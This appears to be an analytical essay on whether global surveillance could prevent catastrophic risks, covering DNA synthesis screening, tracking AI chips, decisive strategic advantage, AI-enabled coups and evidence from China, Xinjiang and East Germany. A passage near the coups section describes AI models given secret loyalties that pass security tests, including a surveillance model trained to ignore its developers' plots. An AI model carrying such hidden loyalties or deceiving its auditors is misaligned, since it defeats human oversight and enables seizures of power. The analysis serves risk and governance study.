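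The policy leaves out researchers without federal funding and everyone outside the United States. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway, since a company that has to screen some orders may find it simplest to screen the rest. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply to newly sold synthesis machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines but doesn't require it. Gronvall also worries that attention to synthetic DNA leaves other ways of altering organisms uncovered. 王 reports that NIST, which has to make the policy work, has received too little money to do so.

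Congress could extend DNA screening requirements to privately funded customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers the new system workable and notes that a wider law has already been drafted. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. It would also set up a site at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

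Foreign suppliers might adopt screening without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions for access to the US market could spread screening abroad, because companies would adopt it to keep their American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Using market access is an easier way to achieve wide coverage than the strong global governance Bostrom pairs with the Panopticon, but it would not influence suppliers that don't want to sell to Americans.

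The screening itself also has to improve. Databases help suppliers find known hazards, but Gammack warns that AI now helps scientists design sequences with little obvious relation to anything in nature. US policy has begun to shift towards screening sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that a federal standard based on function was due to apply from 13 October, but that the promised guidance on how to meet it had not appeared. Suppliers, like software that watches people, have no list of dangers that nobody has seen before. But suppliers can examine the whole sequence, while a camera records only a clear liquid in a tube.

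Nobody has shown how much risk the screening removes. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues didn't test it, because the organisers supplied the materials. But most of the beginners failed even with the materials provided, and an attacker would also have to get past the supplier.

### AI chips and training runs

Advanced AI has a physical bottleneck too. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of manufacturers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how states might use this bottleneck. Under its draft agreement, a coalition of countries would locate existing AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities, and track new ones from the factory. The coalition would put pressure on other countries through sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips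 and chipmaking equipment.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Runs below a lower threshold need no approval or monitoring. Inspectors at the monitored facilities would first check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, since the draft is meant to let people keep using current AI.

A good AI chip of the generation sold in 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about a month and ten would need about eight years. The limit is strict, because outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used around 20 times as much computation to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. But inspectors searching for runs of this size would be looking for warehouses full of expensive hardware, and could leave almost every home and office alone.

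Tracking chips is better suited to stopping dangerous AI than the freedom tag, which was designed for lone plotters. The developers most likely to build a superintelligence are large companies and governments. Tracking would reveal what a big laboratory was doing even if every employee was lawfully following instructions. But the scheme needs the consent of governments that may want their own laboratories to win.

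No such agreement is in force, so there is no record to judge it by. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build the means of stopping AI development, which they call an "Off Switch", before deciding whether to use it. Supporters of this plan think it may be the best hope of avoiding extinction, but it has large gaps. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions that they think need answers, including how governments could check what known chips are doing, how much computing power they would have to monitor after a halt, and how viable it is to govern AI through computing power at all.

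### When the bottleneck disappears

The main weakness of every scheme in this section is that the scarce input it relies on may become easy to get. A new danger may also require no scarce input at all, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

AI could move in this direction without any sudden discovery. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After ten years, a model that once took 1,000 chips a month to train could be trained in the same time on about one chip. Barnett and Scher say that solving the safety problem during a halt could take decades, so the limit might have to hold for much longer than ten years. They acknowledge that outsiders can see what AI projects are doing largely because training takes so many chips, and that this could change.

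The draft agreement addresses this by restricting research into AI algorithms as well. That is logical, but it gives up much of the advantage of monitoring physical objects, since ideas don't have serial numbers as chips do. To enforce the restriction, somebody has to know what researchers are working on, and Turchin's AI police, with monitoring tools in every capable research centre, would be one way to find out.

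A similar problem arises if developers no longer need to put their chips in one place. A comment in the forum discussion *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* argues that monitoring data centres will fail if researchers learn to train large models over ordinary internet connections, and predicts that surveillance proposals will then "simply become more invasive". This is plausible, because a government that had spent years telling the public that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would find it hard to announce that its monitoring no longer worked and then do nothing about it.

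People have made the same argument about weapons in general. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, asked an online forum whether the world would eventually need mass surveillance that ignored everything except the largest threats. One reader preferred limited systems modelled on gun control. Companies selling the tools of synthetic biology, for example, could keep records of their sales, as American gun dealers must. Leong replied that this works decently for guns, but he suspected it would fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions.

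He worries about the standard a system has to meet. Gun records are useful even if they prevent only some shootings, whereas a system guarding against a civilisation-ending weapon must rarely fail. But the success of tracking materials depends on how many people can get them, and the ingredients of a more destructive weapon are not necessarily easier to get. Tracking materials works much better against hydrogen bombs than against rifles, because there are hundreds of millions of rifles and hardly any plutonium outside guarded sites.

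So far, most known ways of killing millions require something scarce, such as enriched uranium, a dangerous sample or a well-equipped laboratory. A believer in the vulnerable world hypothesis can rightly object that the next black ball may be a method nobody knows yet, but that is also a problem for watching people, since the cameras' software could not be set to detect an unknown method. Once the method is known, the authorities may not need the cameras if it depends on an input they can restrict within days.

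They can also act earlier to keep inputs scarce. Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. The older machines outside the new US rules illustrate the problem with waiting, since it is much easier to attach conditions to a machine before selling it than to recover it afterwards.

### How much defences can take over

Monitoring does not need to stop as many attacks if the ones it misses can be contained. Suppose there would be 100 attempts to start a pandemic over a century, and that vaccines, hospitals and other defences could stop nine in ten releases from becoming catastrophes. If screening stopped 90 of the attempts, ten would go ahead and one would cause a catastrophe. Without those defences, screening would have to stop 99 attempts to achieve the same result, and a system that misses one plotter in a hundred is far harder to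 build than one that misses one in ten.

Detecting disease early is especially valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means finding it when there are about 25 times fewer cases. Laboratories can test sewage for new viruses, which shows what is spreading in a city without identifying who is ill. This is also surveillance of things rather than people, and it works whether the virus came from an attacker, an accident or an animal. For the same reason, Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, though she also thinks DNA screening is necessary. Bostrom would favour outbreak monitoring, public health and better air filters over more dangerous lines of research.

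Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because they think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. An attacker can choose the weapon, time and place, while defenders have to prepare for every possibility. This is a good reason to keep screening, but defences could still help alongside it. In the example above, defences that stopped only half of releases would halve the number of catastrophes.

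Someone also has to pay for this protection. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they contribute. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, possibly including an "AI danger tax". A few air filters in one office building do little for the rest of the city, so a government that wants such protection will probably have to fund or require it.

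Defence matters even more for attacks on computers. The reader who answered Leong did not expect targeted monitoring to work against cyber weapons, since people can write them on any computer and nearly all computer owners are harmless. The reader thought that strengthening the computers under attack was more promising than spying on computer owners.

### When would watching people still be necessary?

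Watching everyone to prevent a given danger is justified only if four conditions hold. First, the attack requires no input that governments can keep scarce. Second, defences cannot limit the damage to a level civilisation can survive. Third, enough people are both willing and able to attempt the attack. Fourth, the preparations look different from innocent activity, since otherwise surveillance would be no better than customs checks at detecting them.

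It is surprisingly hard to find a danger that meets the first and last of these conditions at once:

| Danger | Scarce input | Do preparations look unusual on camera? | Better target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuclear bomb | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Sometimes | The material |
| Easy nukes | None | Yes, once the method is known | People |
| Engineered pathogen | Synthetic DNA, samples, some equipment | Rarely | The inputs, alongside defences |
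| AI training at today's scale | Thousands of advanced chips | Rarely | The chips |
| AI training on one ordinary computer | None | Rarely | Neither |

Easy nukes satisfy both conditions because Bostrom designed them to make the problem vivid. Real biology is closer to the opposite case, since the work looks ordinary but the ingredients can give it away. That could change if the equipment became as common as kitchen appliances. Governments would lose their best checkpoint, and the cameras would reveal no more than before.

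The last row is the most serious challenge to the idea that surveillance could prevent superintelligence indefinitely. If one person could train it on one computer, inspectors would have no warehouse to find, and a freedom tag would only show somebody typing. The authorities would need a system that understood the code on every screen, which means a capable general AI watching the whole population. Controls on chips might postpone that situation for years, and the time would be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safe. If they had not succeeded by then, it is unclear whether watching people could prevent superintelligence once chip controls no longer did.

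## Would it give its owner decisive power over everyone else?

A surveillance system that misses one plotter in five is a poor defence against an engineered pandemic. It could still be very effective for controlling people, because a government that can find four-fifths of its opponents may not need to find the rest. But to rule the world, its owner would also have to overcome other governments, which have armies, secrets of their own and in some cases nuclear weapons.

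### Decisive and major advantages

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined an AI's decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the term to any state or company that controls such an AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats gaining this advantage and causing a catastrophe with it as separate steps. The same distinction applies to human owners, since a government might hold this power for years and do nothing terrible with it. Everyone else would still depend on the government's choice not to use it against them.

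*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Surveillance alone can't meet this test, because a state might see that a rival was preparing for war and still have no way to prevent it.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out in 2018 that an AI could pose a catastrophic risk to human society with a much smaller lead, one not necessarily large enough to rule it. He called this a major strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for states. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from attacking them outright. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection too.

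The difference between a major and a decisive advantage matters because the holder of a major advantage can start a war for control of the world without being able to win it. Turchin accepts Sotala's distinction and says that most of the narrow AI methods he describes would give only a major advantage. He also says that the smaller the lead, the riskier and more violent the attempt to use it. Yet his plan requires a decisive advantage from the start, which by his own account narrow AI would usually not provide.

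### Turchin's four steps

Turchin's plan, which he does not recommend, has a superpower do the following:

1. Gain a decisive advantage and know that it has one.
2. Use the advantage to take over the world.
3. Set up the AI police to control every source of global risk.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it proceed slowly along some safe path.

Turchin lists many kinds of narrow AI that might provide the advantage, from software for planning wars to software for designing weapons, and thinks the superpower would probably have to combine several. He favours the kind that produces "informational dominance", in which a state knows all its enemies' secrets and keeps all its own. The state could learn enough about a rival's forces to disable them, or show that it could do so and demand surrender and inspections. Turchin thinks this might allow an "almost peaceful" takeover. Informational dominance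 would also make the third step easier, because the state could turn the system it had used to watch foreign governments into the AI police, whereas a program that was only good at planning wars would be no use for policing laboratories.

He considers a superpower's intelligence agency the most likely builder. Such an agency has money, secret sources of data and the backing of a nuclear-armed government. The US National Security Agency, for example, had about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion. An intelligence agency can also read everything outside researchers publish without publishing anything itself. He believed only the United States and China had the resources and determination for a project of this size.

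An intelligence agency seems less likely to have a technical lead now than it did in 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing projects to build superintelligence. An agency can buy or commandeer a company's models, but the company's staff would know what the agency had, and a rival government might buy or steal something similar. The agency's more distinctive assets are its data and its legal power to collect more. These could make ordinary software very powerful, as Turchin expected.

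Turchin expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year, so even a successful agency would have to act quickly. He gives no calculation for this figure, though it fits his view that the window before AGI would be short.

### How would a state know that it was ahead?

A state might have a decisive advantage and not realise it. Turchin's example is the American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War. In 1947, two years before its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which made its rivals less certain of their lead. He concludes that a state would need rather invasive surveillance of its opponents to be sure of beating them.

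He uses the breaking of the Enigma cipher to show that informational dominance can be easier to recognise than other kinds of lead. He argues that the Allied codebreakers probably knew they were ahead because the Axis didn't mention any similar codebreaking of its own and didn't adopt harder codes, as it would have done if it had understood how weak its codes were.

In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its U-boats, and the Allies could not read most of their messages for about ten months. Meanwhile, German naval codebreakers were reading many of the messages that directed Allied convoys, until the Allies changed the cipher in mid-1943. Each side was reading the other's secrets while trusting its own codes. An enemy that has broken your cipher has good reason to hide it, so seeing no sign of a breach is poor evidence that you are ahead.

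The Allies benefited from breaking Enigma only while the Germans kept using it, so they went to great lengths to hide their success. Nobody, by contrast, could hide a global surveillance system that watched eight billion people. And even with Enigma broken, the Allied armies took years to defeat Germany.

If a state wrongly believes it has a decisive lead, the result could be disastrous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a decisive advantage. Its analysts would recognise a real advantage 90 per cent of the time, and would report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none. If they tell their leaders that the country can take over the world, they will be wrong about two times in three. These figures are invented, but they show why leaders would need very good evidence before believing they had such a rare advantage. Turchin warns that a takeover attempt based on a mistaken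 estimate could lead to world war.

### Installing the system abroad

Turchin's superpower would need intelligence on its rivals to be sure of defeating them, and it would have to defeat them before it could monitor their citizens. These requirements are not quite circular, because spying on a government is a much smaller task than monitoring a population. A few thousand well-chosen targets might reveal most of what a foreign leadership was planning. But successfully spying on a government would not give the superpower population-wide surveillance, such as cameras in a billion homes.

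Timing is also a problem, because Bostrom allows many years for building a High-tech Panopticon and Turchin's lead lasts only one. To fit everyone outside its borders with a freedom tag in one year, the United States would have to tag about 21.5 million people a day, most of them against their governments' wishes. The superpower would therefore have to use the year for something quicker that prevented its rivals from recovering, such as disarming them, and build the surveillance afterwards.

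Decisive power over everyone else would mean controlling foreign territory. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a common minimum for controlling a hostile population, which is 28 million for a country of 1.4 billion people. A government that had surrendered could provide most of them, as Japanese officials kept running Japan under American orders after 1945. An occupier could also begin with less than universal monitoring. Inspectors at laboratories and data centres might be enough to enforce a ban on today's large AI projects, though they would not find the lone plotters the Panopticon was designed to catch.

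Rivals would also take countermeasures. Osama bin Laden gave up telephones and the internet and relied on couriers, and it took the United States almost ten years after the September 2001 attacks to find him. A government that did the same would work slowly and badly, but it could protect its most important secrets. Turchin's more extreme ideas, such as spying robots the size of a grain of salt, are meant to overcome such precautions, but nobody has built them.

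Rivals might also steal the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third of five levels of security, of which only the highest would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A thief who copied the software would wipe out much of the owner's lead. Rivals would be just as tempted to steal the surveillance data. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Intimate information about everyone on Earth would be far more valuable, and whoever stole it would gain some of the informational dominance the owner had built the system to achieve.

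Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may depend more on the distance between competitors than on reaching any particular level first. A state fifteen steps ahead of a rival might dominate it, while a state one step ahead could not. Theft and copying a competitor's published models shorten the distance.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons protect a weaker state only if some of them would survive an attack. Bostrom notes that American war plans leaned more towards striking first until the mid-1960s, by which time both superpowers had forces that could reliably retaliate. Surveillance threatens this balance because it could expose the hidden weapons a state relies on to retaliate.

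But the attack would have to be nearly perfect to remove the danger of retaliation. If a rival has 300 warheads and an attack disables 99 per cent of them, three remain, which could destroy three cities. For a 95 per cent chance of leaving none, each warhead's chance of surviving could be no more than about one in 5,800, assuming that each survives or fails independently of the others. In practice, a single flaw in the attack might save dozens at once.

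*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the military advantage of superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI systems began improving themselves rapidly. His argument depends on a machine that can invent new weapons and strategies faster than the rest of the world can respond. A narrow system that finds people and objects would not have that ability, so even if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, that gives little reason to think the AI police would give their owner decisive power.

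The surveillance could be dangerous even if it were not good enough for conquest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that an adversary can locate a country's weapons may undermine deterrence. A government that believed it was about to lose its ability to retaliate might put its forces on higher alert and react to ambiguous warnings. This could draw the system's owner into a nuclear war it never meant to start.

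A cautious owner might stop well short of a direct attack. It could use what it learned to win trade negotiations, blackmail officials and expose foreign spies, each time doing too little to justify a nuclear response. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of power subnuclear dominance, and narrow surveillance seems more likely to give its owner that than control of a world government.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

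Hendrycks and colleagues think states would try to disable a rival's AI project before it reached superintelligence, because a rival that succeeded could dominate them and one that lost control of its AI could destroy them. They might begin by spying on the project and secretly degrading its training runs, then attack its computers openly, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers and may postpone superintelligence.

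They say a project is likely to fail if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. If four rivals each had an independent 30 per cent chance of disabling it, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

One critic, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that this standoff exists by default. The standoff requires each power to take superintelligence seriously, believe that its rivals do too, and expect them to risk escalation to stop it. States have often failed to act on much clearer threats. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Superintelligence is also harder to define than a bomb, so a government could easily persuade itself that the critical moment had not yet come. Even successful sabotage might gain only a few months, and the critic expects human saboteurs to become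 less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors.

Barnett and Scher share part of this doubt. They think such a standoff stays stable only if states can closely observe and interfere with one another's AI projects. The projects' security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for foreign governments to get in, which would be hard to design.

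All of them discuss the race to build highly capable AI, but a narrow surveillance system is a different target. An agency gradually improving its databases would seem to be doing its usual work. The system wouldn't necessarily need one enormous training run, so there might never be an obvious moment to strike. Rivals would probably find it hard to stop a state from building the system at home. They could disrupt it much more easily in their own countries by jamming its signals, smashing its cameras and arresting anyone who helped to install them. Sabotage therefore seems a fairly strong defence against global surveillance, though a weak one against a state's surveillance of its own people.

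### A single dominant superpower

Global surveillance would need a state strong enough to impose it, unless the major powers agreed to run it jointly. Bostrom says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He adds that the hypothesis does not necessarily require the superpower to use only legitimate means.

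This describes what would meet his conditions and is not a recommendation. But a state that could compel every other state, including the nuclear powers, to accept surveillance would have a decisive strategic advantage or something very close to it. So for those who accept the hypothesis, the power that critics fear is one possible solution. The superpower could promise to use that power only in emergencies, but it would also decide what counted as an emergency.

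Barnett and Scher examine a version of this in their scenario of a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. To keep that control, it would then need some form of surveillance to know what foreign laboratories were doing. The project would also need to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep control of its own AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive one, and prevent an authoritarian seizure of power at home. Barnett and Scher consider this course unacceptably dangerous. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in as high, and only the risk of misuse as low, since one project could keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

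Turchin thinks a superpower's takeover would more likely serve nationalist or sectarian aims than safety, and that its leaders might go on underestimating the dangers of AI. He still expects them to restrict rival AI projects, because they would have just seen how powerful the technology is. That might delay someone else's superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop the superpower from building its own.

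### Taking power at home

A leader who wants to control his own country avoids most of these obstacles. He has no foreign army to defeat, and nuclear deterrence doesn't protect his citizens from him. The cameras, telephone records and tax files already exist, and he may have legal authority to use them. But he still depends on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders, and allies can change sides.

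AI surveillance reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If officers spent five minutes reviewing each person every 100 days, a country of 100 million would need about 17,000 officers, or one for every 5,800 people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a little over 16 million people, or one for every 180, not counting informers. This comparison overstates the software's advantage because it leaves out the police who would make the arrests. But a ruler can choose 17,000 people for their loyalty much more carefully than the half a million he would need at the East German rate.

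The owner could also use the system to watch his own security forces. People planning to remove a leader have to find out who agrees with them without alerting anyone who doesn't. If he can see which generals have begun meeting in private, he can replace them before they reach an agreement. The system need not be very accurate for this, because a frightened ruler might be willing to dismiss ten loyal officers to remove one conspirator, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a court.

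Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider more advanced systems in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI more broadly capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this might become easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could build in secret loyalties that went undetected in security tests and took effect later. A few insiders could also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy, persuasion and cyber operations.

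Surveillance could help with the first of these three mechanisms by exposing resistance among the people who remained in their posts, though it is not one of the three itself and would not replace an army on its own. A surveillance system would also be a good place to hide a secret loyalty. If a government relied on an AI model to detect conspiracies, and the model's developers had trained it to overlook their own, the police might watch everyone else and never receive a warning about the developers. An auditor who tested the model on staged plots would find nothing wrong unless a plot involved the developers.

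A company with no police of its own could reach this position by supplying a system that the government could no longer do without. It might also try to use its data directly to influence voters. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on the 2016 US election, but having information about millions of people did not give it control over them. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the firm had mainly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that its predictions about people were probably much less accurate outside the data used to build them. Turchin's claim that "in some sense" a world takeover using AI had already happened when the firm worked on that election greatly overstates the case. A government with the same information about people can also arrest them, tax them and decide whether they may travel, so for now the greater danger lies with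 states and the companies they come to depend on.

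## What has AI surveillance done for the governments that use it?

China is the best place to test whether AI surveillance helps a government keep control, because its local governments publish many of their purchases, including face recognition software. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined nearly 3 million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make face recognition software. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

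### Unrest and face recognition in China

The police bought more of this software after unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

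Something else could cause both the unrest and the purchases, since a boom town might have more strikes and also more money for the police. To separate the effect of unrest from such causes, the researchers used the weather. When protests are breaking out across China, a thunderstorm affects whether one happens in a particular city, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest that the weather helped to explain raised purchases by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That larger figure is somewhat fragile because the calculation includes a random step, and when the researchers repeated it 100 times, the median estimate was 0.24.

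Whether the software reduced later unrest is harder to establish, because the cities that bought the most already had the most unrest. The researchers compared how cities with different amounts of face recognition responded to the same kind of weather. In a city with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation shift towards protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a city with one standard deviation more of the software, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. The rise was smaller by half or more in cities that had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no clear difference.

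Face recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks didn't reduce unrest either. This is good evidence against the idea that the calmer cities were simply richer or better run. But nobody assigned the software to cities at random, so the police in cities that bought more may also have changed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The simplest estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, though estimates that adjust for population differences reach it.

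The study can't show how the software had its effect. Police might have used it to arrest organisers, or people might have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to identify them. Fewer protests also don't necessarily mean a safer regime, since local protests in China are often about wages or land and rarely threaten the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

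They also found that local police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the argument that AI surveillance lets a ruler depend on fewer people, although the police still needed many officers.

The companies benefited too. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for shops and other commercial customers. One likely reason is that the contracts gave firms access to police data, such as street video, to train their software on. Firms with such contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting.

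"AI-tocracy" describes AI and autocracy as reinforcing each other. Unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts help companies improve their software, and the better software helps to suppress unrest. The evidence for each link is reasonably good, but the study covers only about seven years and one technology, so it doesn't establish that the cycle will continue. The paper also notes that autocracies discourage innovation, for instance by threatening to seize successful businesses.

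### How far has it spread?

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that at least 75 of the 176 countries it examined were using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 used face recognition and 52 used "smart policing", which includes software that predicts crime. Steven Feldstein, who led that research, wrote in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) that entrenched autocracies were eager users but more open political systems were adopting the same tools.

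In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China had the most deals (250), followed by the United States (215). These totals include sales to private companies as well as governments, so the 136 importing countries are not necessarily all surveillance states. The totals also leave out any deals the sellers kept secret.

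The mature democracies in the sample had imported more, averaging 18 deals each, against eight to nine for autocracies and weak democracies. Democracies tend to be richer and import more of everything. But after allowing for wealth and distance, and comparing AI with other advanced technologies, the researchers found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

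Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a seven to ten percentage point higher chance of a purchase that year. They bought more Chinese weapons in those years too. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States.

Of 21 undemocratic or weakly democratic countries that had imported an above-average amount of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had imported less. This is consistent with the technology keeping rulers in power, but the numbers are tiny. If imports made no difference, chance alone would put at most one of the six countries that democratised in the high-import group about one time in nine.

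Elections also became less free and fair in countries that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the decline both probably came from a ruler's decision to tighten control, and a ruler who decides this will usually rig elections and buy weapons as well as cameras. They don't claim that the imports caused the decline.

Spending is a poor measure of how much a government can see. According to Key4biz's *L’analisi di ASviS. Sorveglianza si massa e fine della privacy*, eleven African countries have invested more than $2 billion in Chinese technology for recognising faces and tracking movements. Nigeria spent over $470 million of this on 10,000 cameras, which is about $47,000 per camera and roughly one camera for every 23,000 Nigerians. This network may help police watch a few squares and main roads in the capital, but it is far from a High-tech Panopticon.

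### Xinjiang

The fullest known case of AI-assisted control is in Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people in north-west China. Nearly half of them are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. After several deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, the authorities built a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the system combines people's biometric and medical records, electricity and water use, locations and digital communications with other data, including a database of second-hand cars.

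For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered the mobile app that officers used with the system. The app directed police towards people who used too much electricity, seldom spoke to their neighbours or often avoided using the front door. It also flagged dozens of ordinary internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Officers could use it to record whether somebody had donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

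A leaked government bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, shows that the platform produced the names of more than 24,000 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Within days, the authorities had detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for internment camps, and putting another 706 in criminal detention.

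Human Rights Watch later examined a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Only about a tenth were detained for terrorism or extremism, even by the authorities' own broad definitions. One woman came under suspicion for "links to sensitive countries" after receiving four calls from her sister's foreign phone number. Estimates of the total number of detainees reach a million or more. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China denies this and says the camps were vocational training centres that it has since closed.

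The Chinese government also says that terrorist attacks in Xinjiang stopped after 2016. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the platform could identify terrorists. A state that locks up about one in twelve of a region's Muslims will probably catch some would-be attackers, whatever method it uses to choose detainees.

Xinjiang had cameras with software meant to recognise Uyghur faces, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations showing that the authorities used simple rules, rather than machine learning, to decide whom to detain. A clerk with a long list of forbidden behaviour could have applied many of the same rules, but computers made it possible to apply them to millions of people at once.

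Xinjiang also needed many more officers. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs in recruitment notices there in the year to mid-2017. That is one new post for every 250 residents, on top of the existing police. The ratio is not far from East Germany's, which was one full-time secret police officer for every 180 people. Elsewhere in China, police forces hired fewer people after buying face recognition. The reason may be that preventing an occasional protest takes much less labour than searching, interning and re-educating a whole people.

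### Trust, income and speech

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had no face recognition, but enough time has passed to measure how its surveillance affected the people who lived under it. The Stasi recruited informers more heavily in some districts than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) uses this difference to compare largely similar neighbouring counties on either side of district borders, based on surveys taken after Germany reunified in 1990.

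People in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, spent more time unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. These differences lasted for years after the Stasi was dissolved. The comparison is fairly strong because people on both sides of the border had lived under the same government and economic system.

People who don't trust one another find it hard to organise against a ruler, which makes him safer. But they also do less business together, so he has less to tax.

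Cameras may not damage trust in the same way that informers did. Stasi informers were often colleagues or friends, so people who learned about the system had reason to doubt those closest to them. A camera gives people less reason to suspect their neighbours, but it records continuously, and software can search the recordings years later.

Surveillance can change what people read and say even when nobody punishes them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views of those articles fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Reading the articles was legal, and hardly any of the readers could have been in danger of arrest.

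This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else in the news could explain part of the fall, although other kinds of articles did not show the same drop. It also measures reading, which people give up more easily than protest, so someone who avoids an article about car bombs may still go to a demonstration if angry enough.

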